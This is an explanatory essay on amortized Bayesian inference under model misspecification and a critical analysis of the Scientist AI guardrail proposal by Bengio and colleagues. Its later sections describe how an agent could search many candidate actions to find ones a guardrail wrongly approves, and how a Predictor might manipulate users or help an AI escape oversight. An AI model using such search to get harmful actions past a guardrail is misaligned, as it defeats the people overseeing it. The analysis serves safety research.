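When a model is misspecified, real data often differ from anything the model would simulate. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that a converged Markov chain still returns the posterior Bayes' rule gives for the assumed model, however badly that model describes reality. A neural network may instead return a distribution that no coherent Bayesian update would produce.

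Suppose an electrical fault makes the pump's sensor trip on all of 100 runs. None of the three hypotheses describes this, but the exact posterior still favors the cracked shaft over the worn bearing by about 10³⁰ to 1, so the harm bound is 20%. Probably none of 100,000 simulated pumps would trip the sensor more than 80 times, so the network's output for 100 trips depends on how its weights extrapolate. It might favor the cracked shaft, but it might also assign 99% to the sound pump. If the cracked shaft then fell out of the plausible set, the harm bound would drop to 0.1%.

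Even when the model class is wrong, an exact posterior favors the hypothesis closest to the true data distribution. Wang and Blei proved that a variational posterior for a smooth model converges to the same hypothesis. Variational inference fits q to the observed data, but an amortized network fits q to simulated data, so it has no such guarantee when the simulated data differ from the observed data.

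*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann et al., 2025) shows that a network's posterior can be wrong even when the data are not extreme. The network estimated ten unknown means from one noisy measurement of each. Both the priors and the noise were normal with variance 1. When all the measurements were near 2, the posterior variance of each mean should have been 0.5, but the network's was practically zero. Under the assumed model, about 3% of simulated data sets would lie at least this far from the center. The network was trained on only 1,024 simulations, and more would help in this region.

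Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, tested a task closer to a guardrail's, comparing rival models. One model gave two groups of measurements the same mean, and the other gave them separate means. All the methods were fairly accurate on data from the second model. They then shifted the two groups in opposite directions, so that neither model described the data well. Networks that directly estimated either the models' posterior probabilities or the probability each model gave to the data could no longer estimate the evidence for one model over the other. Estimating the unknown means within each model and then calculating the evidence with Bayes' rule worked better, although some error remained for the largest shift.

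Misspecification can also cause harm when the data look normal. A pump with a loose coupling typically trips the sensor on 35 of 100 runs, about one standard deviation above the average for a worn bearing. The simulations include many counts near 35, so a well-trained network would return an accurate posterior over the three wrong hypotheses. The harm bound would be 1%, the same as with exact inference.

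### Training on real data

Mishra and colleagues' remedy uses the fact that Bayes' rule gives the same value of P(D) for every hypothesis:

P(D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / P(h | D)

If q replaces the exact posterior, the right-hand side usually varies from one hypothesis to another. *Self-consistency* training penalizes the variance of the logarithm of that side. The penalty doesn't require knowing the true hypothesis, so engineers can apply it to real data.

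In the experiment with ten unknown means, adding 32 unlabeled data sets gave nearly perfect posteriors, even for measurements well outside both kinds of training data. In a second experiment, the researchers modeled changes in air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. They used 1,024 simulations and applied the penalty to real data from eight countries. The standard network was highly inaccurate for many countries. With the penalty, its estimates closely matched those of a reliable Markov chain program for all but one country.

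The penalty works best when the likelihood is known. If the system learns both the likelihood and the posterior, it can satisfy the penalty with a constant likelihood and a posterior equal to the prior. The experiments evaluate the penalty only at hypotheses drawn from q, so the penalty can miss an explanation that q omits, as the k̂ diagnostic can.

Self-consistency can at best restore the posterior of the assumed model. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore also try to correct the model in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025). Their method learns how real observations differ from the simulator's output, represents the difference as extra random noise, and trains the posterior network to account for it.

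They tested it on four simulated problems, with 100,000 simulations, 10,000 unlabeled observations from the "real" process and 1,000 test cases. In the first problem, dead cells were missing from the centers of tumors. In the second, some weekend infections appeared in Monday's figures. The third had 20% measurement noise where the simulator assumed 5%, and the fourth used stars from an unusual population. The table shows how closely the credible sets' actual coverage matched their stated coverage. Zero is ideal, and negative values indicate overconfidence.

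| Problem | Standard network | Self-consistency | Fixed error model | Learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor cells | −0.44 | −0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum | −0.45 | −0.41 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Star spectra | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

The fixed error model worked only when its assumed errors resembled the real ones. The learned error model was never overconfident, though it was underconfident in the pendulum test. Self-consistency didn't improve coverage. One likely reason is that the exact posterior of a wrong model can itself be overconfident. But the self-consistency tests also used a learned likelihood, so they don't show how much each factor contributed.

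The learned model gave poor coverage with very few real observations, and the researchers still have to choose what form the error can take. They acknowledge that even the best error model of that form isn't guaranteed to give correct coverage. A guardrail would also have no observations of untried actions from which to learn how the simulator is wrong about them.

### Changing the training set or the query

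Kelly and colleagues' own method combines two corrections. *Preconditioning* reduces estimation error by giving more weight in training to simulations that resemble the observed data. A robust step then allows for large errors in some features of the data by sampling corrected versions of those features and passing them to the network.

In one test, the model allowed only positive values, but 5% of the 200 observations came from a distribution centered on −1. The smallest observation was therefore usually impossible under the model. The parameter value that best matched the mean and variance, ignoring the minimum, counted as correct. Across 100 repetitions, with 20,000 simulations per data set, the standard network's 95% intervals never contained the correct value. The robust step alone raised coverage to 30%, and preconditioning alone raised it to 17% or 19%, depending on how it selected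 simulations. Using both raised coverage to 98% or 85%, again depending on the selection method.

Both corrections are therefore necessary in this example. However, preconditioning gives up much of the speed of amortized inference because the system must train a new network for each data set. The target also depends on the researchers' judgment that the minimum was irrelevant, but an impossible minimum is strong evidence that the model is wrong. The robust step can show which features fit badly, so engineers can still investigate them.

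*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts a trained network's input without changing the network. Many networks take as input a short numerical summary of the data, such as a mean and a variance. The method searches for a summary such that the data typical of it best match the observations, using a measure of distance that limits the influence of outliers.

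The researchers replaced up to half of 100 observations with data from another source. Their method was more accurate than the standard network on simulated time series and on microscope images of molecules, some of which they replaced with pure noise. On the epidemic model, it performed worse than a network trained with a fixed error model. Their theorem covers only very small amounts of contamination, and in one test the method performed worse when a large proportion of the data was contaminated.

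Treating outliers as contamination can be dangerous in a guardrail. If five of 100 pressure readings show the spikes that precede a burst, a method that estimates the summary typical of the other 95 may discard those spikes.

Amortization also works with lower learning rates. In *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026) train one network that takes the learning rate as an input, so engineers can compare many rates without repeating the inference. This reduces the computation needed for the repair but doesn't add any hypotheses.

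### Checks and fallbacks

The table lists the main checks on an amortized posterior. The first requires only simulated data, and the second and fourth also require a likelihood that a computer can evaluate.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based calibration | Wrong uncertainty on average over simulated data | Misspecification and errors on particular data sets |
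| Importance reweighting | Wrong relative weights among the hypotheses that q produces | Hypotheses that q never produces, and misspecification |
| Out-of-simulation detector | Real data unlike the simulations | Misspecification that leaves the data looking normal |
| Comparison with a Markov chain | A network that differs from the model's own posterior | Misspecification, and explanations that the chain never reaches |

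*Simulation-based calibration* draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data from it and checks where that value falls in the network's posterior. Over many repetitions, 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. A trained network computes posteriors so quickly that engineers can test it on hundreds of simulated data sets.

Kühmichel and colleagues stress that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a network would pass if it ignored the readings and always output the prior for the pump, because 20% of the simulated pumps have cracked shafts. Testing how accurately the network recovers the true hypothesis would expose this mistake. Neither test can reveal misspecification, because both take their hypotheses and data from the model. The three-hypothesis network could pass both perfectly even if the real pump had a loose coupling.

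Importance reweighting checks the answer for the actual data. It weights hypotheses drawn from q by the same ratios r that the k̂ diagnostic uses. The *effective sample size*, (Σr)² / Σr², indicates how many equally weighted draws the sample is equivalent to. If 999 of 1,000 draws have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 999, the effective sample size is only about 4, because one draw carries half the total weight in the corrected average. Like k̂, this check does not detect when q has lost a whole explanation.

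An out-of-simulation detector measures how far the real data, or the network's summary of them, lie from the simulated data. Its sensitivity depends on how distance is defined. Suppose the pump with the loose coupling runs 10,000 times and trips the sensor 3,500 times. The simulated counts cluster around 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000, and 3,500 is about 11 standard deviations above the nearest cluster. A detector that measures distance from each cluster would raise an alarm, but one that treats all the simulations as a single cluster would not, because 3,500 is only half a standard deviation from the overall mean. Kühmichel and colleagues mention an extra training loss that brings the summaries closer to a normal distribution, to suit simple distance measures like the single-cluster one.

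*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) combines the checks in stages. The system accepts the network's answer if the diagnostics are good, tries importance reweighting if they are not, and runs Markov chains if that fails too. It saves time by starting the chains from the network's draws. Running chains separately for every data set in the paper's experiments would have taken about 10 days of GPU time. But if the network has missed an explanation, all the chains may start near the explanations it found, and they can then agree with one another while still missing the one it missed.

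The fallback corrects errors in the computation but leaves the hypothesis class unchanged. If the detector raises an alarm after 10,000 runs of the pump with the loose coupling, a converged Markov chain will still put nearly all the weight on the worn bearing, and the harm bound will be as wrong as before. A guardrail should therefore block the action after an alarm until engineers have examined the model, even if the slower calculation appears to resolve the problem.

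## The Scientist AI argument for a predictor that only approximates the posterior

The harm bound needs an exact posterior or a strict limit on the approximation error, and amortized networks provide neither. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, tries to do without either. The central component of their Scientist AI is the Predictor, a neural network that only approximates a Bayesian posterior. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a Predictor whose errors add up to a serious harm, without requiring the errors to be small.

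### Statements, explanations and abstention

The Predictor takes a context x and a statement y, which is either true or false and is written in ordinary language, mathematics or code. It outputs a probability Q(y | x), which should match the exact posterior probability P(y | x).

Before training, a process called *contextualization* rewrites the raw data. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record of what someone said. If a technician reports that the pump's shaft is sound, the data set records only that the technician wrote this on a certain date. "The shaft is sound" becomes a *latent* statement, which nobody observed directly and whose probability the Predictor must estimate. This is meant to let the system learn from human text without adopting the writers' mistakes or goals.

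Contextualization could also reduce the problem of faulty accident logs, because the data would establish only that no harm was logged. The hypotheses would still have to model recording errors accurately. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve and leave the algorithm to later work. They also require the training objective to be zero when Q equals the posterior on every query and positive otherwise, but they don't commit to a particular formula.

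A second network, the *Explainer*, proposes latent statements that bear on a query. The Predictor estimates their probabilities, and the system averages over the possibilities. For the pump, the Explainer might propose "the shaft is cracked". If the Predictor gives this a probability of 26%, and puts the chance of a burst at 20% with a crack and 0.75% without one, the average is 5.8%. This can correct a direct answer that is inconsistent with the Predictor's other probability estimates. It helps less if the Explainer never proposes the crack, because the result then depends on how well the Predictor accounts for a crack without being queried about it.

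Finally, a guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm H if the system releases the answer and if it abstains, and compares the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

increase = log-odds of H after release − log-odds of H after abstaining

If the increase reaches a threshold, the system outputs "no prediction". With a threshold of 0.1, an answer may raise the background risk from 1% to about 1.1%, or from one in a million to about 1.1 in a million. The rule assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice, which may be false in an emergency.

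This guardrail uses the posterior average risk rather than the risk under the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis. Even an exact average can be well below the true risk, as in the cracked shaft example, but the average is much easier to approximate than the plausible set.

### The accuracy argument

The accuracy argument rests on Assumption 4.13. Let λ be the distribution of the queries that the system receives in deployment, and let Q_t be the Predictor after t training steps. The assumption is that there are error limits δ_t, shrinking to zero, for which

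λ(queries where |Q_t − P| > δ_t) → 0 as t → ∞

So as training continues, the Predictor comes close to the posterior on nearly all the queries it receives.

From this, Bengio and colleagues derive a property they call *epistemic caution* (Proposition 4.14). For a chosen level ρ, the Predictor fails on a query if it is overconfident relative to the posterior. With ρ = 2%, it fails if its estimate is below 1% when the posterior probability is above 2%, or above 99% when the posterior probability is below 98%. Every failure involves an error of more than ρ/2, here one percentage point. Once δ_t is below one point, failures can occur only on the exceptional queries, whose share tends to zero by assumption.

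The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. It gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't show how much training is enough. The guarantee also takes longer to cover small risks. To rule out estimates below one in a million when the posterior probability is above two in a million, δ_t must be below one in a million.

A guardrail must approve or reject each query, so Claim 4.18 adds a safety margin. If the error is at most δ, an estimate below the threshold minus δ implies a posterior probability below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues allow this guarantee to fail with a small probability β. But β is the failure rate across all queries, and the failures may be concentrated among the approved ones. If the Predictor wrongly judges 1 query in 10,000 safe and the guardrail approves 1 query in 100, then 1% of the approvals are mistakes.

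The margin must also suit the guardrail, which compares log-odds, whereas Assumption 4.13 limits the absolute error of a probability. The error limit must therefore be much smaller than the risks the system is meant to detect. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this error to future work.

They also concede that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare this to an established scientific theory that fails when experimenters test it in a new regime.

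### When an agent chooses the queries

Rare errors matter more if something searches for them. If the Predictor misjudges 1 query in 10,000 as safe, an agent that asks about 10,000 independent candidate actions has a 63% chance of finding at least one misjudged action. With 100,000 candidates, the chance is above 99.99%. If the dangerous actions are also the most rewarding, as in the exploding bandit, the agent will carry out a misjudged action whenever it finds one.

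Assumption 4.13 formally covers this situation, because λ is the distribution of queries the deployed system receives, including those an agent selects. But the error rate under λ depends on which candidates the agent submits. If it submits all 10,000, an error rate of 0.01% looks excellent, yet the agent still gets its dangerous action through. If it predicts the guardrail's mistakes and submits only the most promising candidate, 63% of the submitted queries may be misjudged. The assumption then requires that rate to fall to zero with training. This is the right requirement, but assuming that it is met amounts to assuming that the guardrail withstands the agent's search.

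The assumption also uses the same λ throughout training. But an agent that looks for the current Predictor's mistakes will ask different questions each time the Predictor changes, because correcting one set of mistakes leads the agent to look for others.

With unlimited computation, the Predictor would reach the posterior, which is the only minimum of the training objective, and would have no errors for an agent to find. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their analysis of systems whose training stops before that point.

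### A bound on training a dangerous Predictor

The safety argument concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that always abstains. The exact posterior gives the probability of H in both cases.

They then sort all possible Predictors into *loss bands*, groups with nearly the same value of the training objective. Two numbers describe the danger within the bands:

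- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

Theorem 5.26 states that at every training step,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Training determines how likely the Predictor is to be in each band. Within each band, the dangerous fraction was at most R_shell before training, and training multiplied it by at most C_bad. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is a weighted average of the resulting fractions, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell, which completes the proof.

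If R_shell is 10⁻¹² and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is instead 10¹², the bound is 1 and excludes nothing. The theorem requires only that C_bad is finite, so it is useful only if both numbers are small enough. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are, but they don't prove it for any particular harm, and they state that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

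The theorem does not require exact inference because it allows a Predictor to make many large errors, provided they don't combine to bring about H. Under the harm bound, by contrast, one badly underestimated hypothesis could invalidate the guarantee. The Scientist AI argument is therefore meant for harms that require many mistaken approvals, such as an AI system gradually escaping human oversight. It is of little use for the pump, where a single mistaken approval is enough to cause a burst.

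### Are coordinated errors rare?

The argument that R_shell is small goes back to an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, in which Bengio argued that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of predictors. The 2026 paper illustrates the idea with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose severe harm to 100 users requires 100 wrongly approved messages to each of them, and 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

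Bengio and colleagues present this number as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A neural network generalizes by treating similar inputs similarly, so its errors on similar inputs tend to occur together. If 1 Predictor in 1,000 fails to recognize gradual manipulation in general, that one weakness could produce all 10,000 errors, and the dangerous fraction would be about 1 in 1,000, vastly higher than under independence. Such a Predictor would count as dangerous even without a hidden goal, because the definition depends only on the resulting harm. R_shell therefore has to include blind spots as well as deception.

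An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. It represents the errors of the Predictors in a band as points on a sphere with d dimensions, one for each independent way of being wrong. Only m of these dimensions matter for the harm. On average, a share m/d of the squared error falls in them, and a Predictor is dangerous if the share reaches some higher value v. If the points are spread evenly over the sphere, the dangerous fraction is at most

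exp(−(d/2) × KL(v ‖ m/d))

where KL is the divergence between two coins with those probabilities of heads. With d = 10,000, m = 100 and v = 10%, the bound is about 10⁻³¹⁴. With d = 100, m = 1 and the same v, it is only about 0.07%.

The strength of the result therefore depends on how many independent ways the network can err. Bengio and colleagues suggest that d is roughly the number of possible queries, which is astronomically large, but can be smaller if errors are unevenly distributed. They warn that the bound can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that many networks share. A network that answers a trillion queries using a few thousand internal features may have far fewer than a trillion independent ways to err.

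### Does training favor dangerous Predictors?

The case for a small C_bad depends on *consequence invariance*, the requirement that training never reward or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The Predictor may learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but the current training run can't use those effects as feedback. This rules out, for example, reinforcement learning from user approval and choosing among saved versions of the network by how well they worked in deployment.

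Bengio and colleagues formalize this as a symmetry. If two futures are equally probable under the prior and share the same past, swapping them should make no difference to training. They prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast influences the direction. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number toward +5 from both sides, because any pull toward +5 comes with an equal pull toward −5 on the other side of zero. It could still steer toward zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper doesn't analyze.

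Consequence invariance is a good reason to doubt that training would teach the Predictor to manipulate people, but a weaker reason to expect a small C_bad, because ordinary fitting can also favor dangerous Predictors. Suppose the data contain few examples of gradual manipulation. Networks from many training runs might all learn to ignore it, since doing so barely worsens their performance on the training objective. If this raised the dangerous fraction in a band from 10⁻¹² to 10%, C_bad would be at least 10¹¹, even though no training signal depended on consequences.

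Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring the objective to give some minimum weight to queries about harm. They also propose testing whether quantities available to the training algorithm, such as gradients, predict which Predictors are dangerous among those with similar losses. If so, C_bad may be large. Red teams could also search for dangerous Predictors in narrow loss bands, and finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small. The claim could still be false if they found none, because the dangerous fraction could be far too small to sample and still too large for the theorem to be useful.

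An agent that searches for errors creates a different difficulty, because it can coordinate them itself even if they are scattered at random. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps and the guardrail wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions, independently of one another. A fixed plan has a 10⁻³⁰ probability of getting through. But if the agent can try 10,000 variants of each step, it has about a 99.95% probability of finding an approved variant of all ten. In a deployment with such an agent, most Predictors with this error rate would count as dangerous, and R_shell would be close to 1. The theorem would still be true but would give no assurance.

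### Safety relative to the posterior

The safety theorem measures danger using the posterior rather than the true process. The paper separately requires a realizable hypothesis class, but the proof of Theorem 5.26 never uses that requirement. The theorem therefore still holds if the hypothesis class is misspecified, though its guarantee may be much less useful.

In the example of the pump with the loose coupling, the posterior over the three wrong hypotheses after many runs assigns a 1% chance to a burst at full speed, when the real chance is 50%. A Predictor that matches this posterior is honest in the paper's sense, since its probabilities follow from the prior and the data. Honesty doesn't help here because the posterior itself is wrong, so the example is an exception to Bengio's summary of the approach in an interview with 80,000 Hours: "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

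Bengio and colleagues say that whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards is a separate question, which their theorems do not settle. They also exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computation.

The argument also assumes *guardrail adequacy*, which means that a system using the exact posterior, with the guardrail in place, would keep the total increase in the log-odds of H within the chosen limit. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.01 and the increases add up, the total is 10, which raises a risk of one in a million to about 2.2%. To keep the total within 0.1, the guardrail would have to limit each answer to an increase of 0.0001. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing up a risk budget in this way, but they leave open how the risks of separate answers combine.

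If guardrail adequacy holds, a Predictor that converges to the posterior becomes as safe as the posterior. This result is simpler than the main theorem and needs neither C_bad nor R_shell. If adequacy fails, the main theorem is undermined too, because the Predictors with the lowest loss are those that most resemble the posterior. Nearly all of them would be dangerous, and R_shell would be close to 1. Better training would then make the system more dangerous, at least until engineers changed the guardrail.

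Even guardrail adequacy concerns only the posterior's estimate of risk. To limit the true risk, engineers would also need evidence that the posterior doesn't underestimate the harm, and if the posterior is misspecified, that evidence can't come from the posterior itself.

### Replies on intractability

Bengio and colleagues address accuracy and safety separately in responding to the objection that exact inference is intractable. On accuracy, they describe their guarantees as asymptotic in data and computation. With finite data and computation, the Explainer should reduce the error, and the guardrail should use wide margins and abstain when uncertainty is large. On safety, they argue that limited computation doesn't by itself create a reward for steering the world, so an approximate Predictor should be no more likely than an exact one to develop hidden goals.

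The second reply is convincing about hidden goals but doesn't address false approvals that arise without them. The first reply works only if the system detects its own errors. An amortized network can give wrong answers with high confidence on data unlike its training examples, and an average over proposed explanations can leave out the harmful one. In both cases, the reported uncertainty may be too low, so the system would not abstain.

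The Explainer does offer one safeguard that a bare network lacks, because its stated reasons are claims that people can inspect and the Predictor can check against one another. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden strategy would have to pass these consistency checks across many answers. They acknowledge that the network might still encode beliefs that can't be put into words, which the checks would miss.

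### Criticism and current work

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier version of the proposal, objects that a system can't learn the correct causal model without acting or making causal assumptions, and that a purely predictive system would fall behind agents that can explore. A commenter replies that some causal assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes generally precede effects. The 2026 paper builds in that assumption. It also lets separate, audited software run searches and tools, and later training runs can include the results. But when the data are consistent with two causal explanations, a good Predictor can only report both, with relative weights that depend on the prior.

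The post also warns that an honest answer to a question such as how to cure cancer might include a plan to build a dangerous agent. The guardrail is meant to withhold such an answer, but this depends on the Predictor correctly estimating the risk of that particular answer, and a single mistake could let the plan through.

Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing the system. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. It also states that the argument is "not an absolute guarantee" and doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. LawZero is now researching those systems.

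There is still no published evidence from a working Predictor. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed three papers. Two describe the proposal and its motivation, and the third reports experiments on whether existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect disturbances to their own internal activations. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

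According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first is meant to be a guardrail that estimates the risk of actions by other AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* also describes the immediate goal as a tool that attaches to existing models. Capable agents would choose the queries this guardrail receives, so its error rate on ordinary queries would be a poor measure of its safety. A more informative test would let an agent search for harmful actions that the guardrail approves, and measure how the number it finds grows with the length of the search.
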